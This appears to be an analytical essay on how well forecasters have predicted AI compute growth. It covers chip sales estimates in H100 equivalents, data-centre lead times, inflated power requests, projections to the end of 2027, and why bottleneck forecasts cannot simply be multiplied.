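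The August score provides little evidence about compute, because the graders dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, along with some old benchmark predictions, and had too little data to score the one about the largest Chinese developer's compute. The rise from 65% to 75% is no bigger than the difference made by the choice of averaging method in February. The graders were also scoring their own scenario, though they marked it down for some clear misses, including its prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

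Compute has therefore grown faster than the scenario assumed, while AI progress overall has been slower. The graders say most of their uncertainty about future AI comes from what a given amount of compute can achieve, which even a perfect forecast of chip sales would not resolve.

Other forecasters made mistakes in both directions too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of predictions for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model scored 81%. But they predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

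### The argument that longer lead times will slow scaling

In 2025 Edelman and Ho argued in an Epoch AI newsletter that compute growth was likely to slow soon. Investors don't know what a much larger stock of chips will earn, so they fund it in steps and wait for the results of each before paying for the next, and the waits get longer as the projects get bigger.

| What the developer must do | Value of its compute | Lead time |
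|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimated from these figures that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and its spending had grown about 2.2-fold in a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Edelman and Ho moved the date to about 2035.

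No slowdown has appeared at the leading developers. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Growth in world chip sales slowed after 2023, but most of that slowdown came before the argument was published.

The main error was about investors, who didn't wait for the returns on one data centre before paying for the next, perhaps because AI revenue was rising so quickly that they saw little need to. Developers also found ways to get computing capacity sooner. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from a rival instead of building its own site, and xAI had built the first phase of Colossus 1 in only 122 days.

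Some of the lead times were also too long. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion campus in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 Epoch AI's data-centre records showed it reaching 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028. Their estimate for Abilene, where the developer aimed for 1.2 GW in 2026, was closer. In November the site had 824 MW for computing hardware, or about 1.0–1.15 GW with cooling.

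The argument about lead times could still prove right for chip factories. A company can rent data centre space from a rival, but it can't get wafers from a factory that hasn't been built. Edelman and Ho allowed for one or two more years of rapid growth in training runs, because developers could devote more of their compute to training. The leading developers are also taking a larger share of the world's chips, so longer lead times might not slow them until that share stops rising.

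### Counting chips that companies don't report

All these comparisons depend on estimated chip sales, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that some of the estimates are based on little evidence. For Amazon, satellite images and company statements suggested that there were about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses. Epoch AI guesses that these are about half of the total, so it estimates a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2–3 million.

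Estimates for Huawei differ even more. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips, the broker Bernstein about 700,000 and the US Commerce Department 200,000. The department's figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI settled on about 800,000 because it considered SemiAnalysis's work the most detailed.

These errors have a limited effect on the world total because Nvidia is much larger and its sales are easier to check. Voronoi's *Ranked*, which is based on figures in H100e, gives Nvidia 65.5% of the compute sold in the fourth quarter of 2025, against 5% for Amazon and 3% for Huawei. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia are also less uncertain. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates sales of 681,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval of 580,000 to 797,000. For one of Google's chips, the TPU v5e, the interval is 184,000 to 443,000.

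Converting different chips into H100e adds another error. Huawei doesn't publish an 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is about twice the 16-bit speed. Even with perfect specifications, H100e wouldn't measure every kind of work well. If the growth rates that Li found lasted for two years, capacity for running AI agents would grow 21-fold, while compute measured in H100e would grow less than sevenfold. A forecast of the supply of AI agents could therefore be wrong by a factor of three even if its H100e figure were exactly right.

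### Power requests and announced sites

Forecasts of electricity demand have the opposite problem, because they often count projects that will never be built. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data centre, applies to utilities in three places and builds wherever it can connect first. The three utilities together record 1.5 GW of new demand. Other applicants have no customer and hope to sell the site once it has a connection. They lose little by applying, because a place in the queue costs far less than a data centre. Longer queues give everyone a reason to apply earlier and in more places, so requests can grow much faster than the real demand for power.

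The data centre that does open won't draw its full 500 MW all the time either. In 2024 the Virginia utility Dominion said its data-centre customers used about 60% of their capacity on average, and experts who spoke to Epoch AI estimated 40–50%. At those rates, the 1.5 GW of requests would produce 200–300 MW of average demand. AI data centres probably run closer to full capacity, because idle chips are expensive, but the duplicate requests would still triple the forecast.

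Announced sites are a more reliable guide than grid requests, though many remain plans for years. Millward reported that when Broadcom described its plan for more than 20 GW in September 2026, it had closed the financing for the first gigawatt. Some plans never go ahead. In early 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

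A forecast based only on Epoch AI's data-centre records would underestimate the world's AI compute, because those records cover only the sites that researchers can see and miss more than half of the total.

Many forecasts also come from companies with a financial interest in them. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, talked about the company's AI business possibly doubling in 2027. If a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, as it has in the past, doubled revenue would mean about 2.6 times as much compute. That is close to the recent trend, so the forecast is plausible even though Tan benefits when investors believe it.

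Sellers' forecasts can also be too low, since a manufacturer that would be left with an empty factory has reason to be cautious. Dean reported in 2025 that TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year and that SK Hynix expected demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to grow at the same rate. Dean bet that both would grow faster. Packaging capacity did roughly double in 2025, and the HBM market nearly doubled in value. It therefore helps to know who would lose money if a forecast turned out too high. TSMC would have an unused factory, whereas most of Broadcom's unused chips would be left with its customers.

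### Compounding to the end of 2027

A small difference in yearly growth makes a large difference after two years. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, 13.3 million of them during that year. If sales grow by a factor of g each year, the total at the end of 2027 is

20 + 13.3 × (g + g²) million H100e

The last two columns of the table allow for chips that are sold but not yet running, assuming that sales rise steadily from quarter to quarter.

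| Yearly growth in sales | Sold in 2026 | Sold in 2027 | Total sold | Running, if installation takes one quarter | Running, if it takes two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 27 million | 53 million | 100 million | 83 million | 69 million |
| 2.5-fold | 33 million | 83 million | 137 million | 108 million | 86 million |
| 3-fold | 40 million | 120 million | 180 million | 137 million | 104 million |

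A figure of 137 million H100e could be the number sold if sales grow 2.5-fold a year, or the number running if sales grow threefold a year and installation takes three months. Two forecasters could therefore publish the same figure even though their sales estimates differ by more than 40 million H100e.

Most of the uncertainty about 2026 has gone. Voronoi's figures imply that designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales grow 2.5-fold a year from there, they will total 33 million in 2026, the same as in the yearly calculation. Li found 2.6-fold growth in total compute, which corresponds to sales growing about 2.4-fold, close to the 2.5-fold rate used here.

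Growth in a single quarter can be a misleading guide to annual growth. Shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e, which would be 16-fold growth if that pace continued for a year. But Google had already bought about 976,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025. From that quarter to the third quarter of 2026, its shipments grew at a rate of about 2.6-fold a year, almost the same as the industry's.

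With 33 million as the figure for 2026, the remaining uncertainties have these effects on the total of 137 million:

| What changes | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sales grow 1.5-fold or 3-fold in 2027 | 103 million | 153 million |
| All sales estimates are 15% too high or too low | 116 million | 157 million |
| Only running chips count, with a delay of two quarters or one | 86 million | 108 million |
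| Every chip sold before 2025 has been retired | 130 million | 137 million |

The total sold depends most on sales growth in 2027. An error of 15% in every estimate, about the margin for Nvidia's chips, would change the total nearly as much, but it would also change the figure for the end of 2025, so the world would still have nearly seven times as much compute as it had then. Dean's forecast of 100 million will be too low if sales grow by about 40% or more in 2027.

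The delay in installing chips matters just as much to developers, because they can only use chips that are running. At 2.5-fold growth, designers would sell about 28 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027, more than they had sold in total by the end of 2025. If data centres aren't ready for them, the delay will lengthen and the number running could fall far below the number sold. The table also leaves out sudden shocks such as a blockade of Taiwan, which would cut sales far below those in its lowest row.

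### Why bottleneck forecasts can't be multiplied

When memory and power are both short, the smaller supply sets how many chips developers can use. Suppose one analyst expects memory makers to supply enough for 80% of the chips that developers want, and another expects data centres to have power for 80%. If both are right, developers get 80%. Multiplying the two forecasts would give 64%, which is too low because chips that were never made don't need power.

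Suppose memory, packaging, wafers and power each have a 70% chance of being plentiful enough for sales to grow 2.5-fold. The chance that all four are sufficient would be 0.7⁴, or 24%, if they were independent, and 70% if they always succeeded or failed together. The true figure is probably between the two, because some of the same factors affect their supply. TSMC and the memory makers both wait for ASML's machines, and AI companies' spending pays for the expansion of all four.

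Taking the lowest of several central estimates errs in the other direction, by overstating supply. Suppose memory and power are each equally likely to support 80 or 120 million H100e, so both central estimates are 100 million. If the two are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one supports only 80 million, and the average outcome is 90 million. If they are perfectly correlated, the average is 100 million. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the shortages are related, and no published forecast has measured this well.

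A shortage of one input can also make another easier to get. Dean calculated that AI data centres would need 62 GW to run 100 million H100e. A power forecast based on 137 million H100e can't be combined with a memory forecast that allows only 100 million, because the smaller number would need about a quarter less power.

High prices also bring in extra supply and substitutes, such as memory production lines switched over from phones and PCs, or gas turbines used in place of a grid connection. This response is one reason chip packaging capacity grew faster than TSMC had planned, and a forecast that simply extends past supply would miss it. But a response to one shortage can cause another, as the rush for turbines did. Only the quicker responses, such as converting existing factory lines, can add much supply by the end of 2027.

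Forecasters' errors are also correlated. Epoch AI in 2024, Dean, and Edelman and Ho all expected less growth than occurred, probably in large part because spending on AI was unexpectedly heavy. Because the three errors share this cause, they are only weak evidence that the next forecast will also be too low. If investors pulled back in 2027, today's projections could likewise all be too high.
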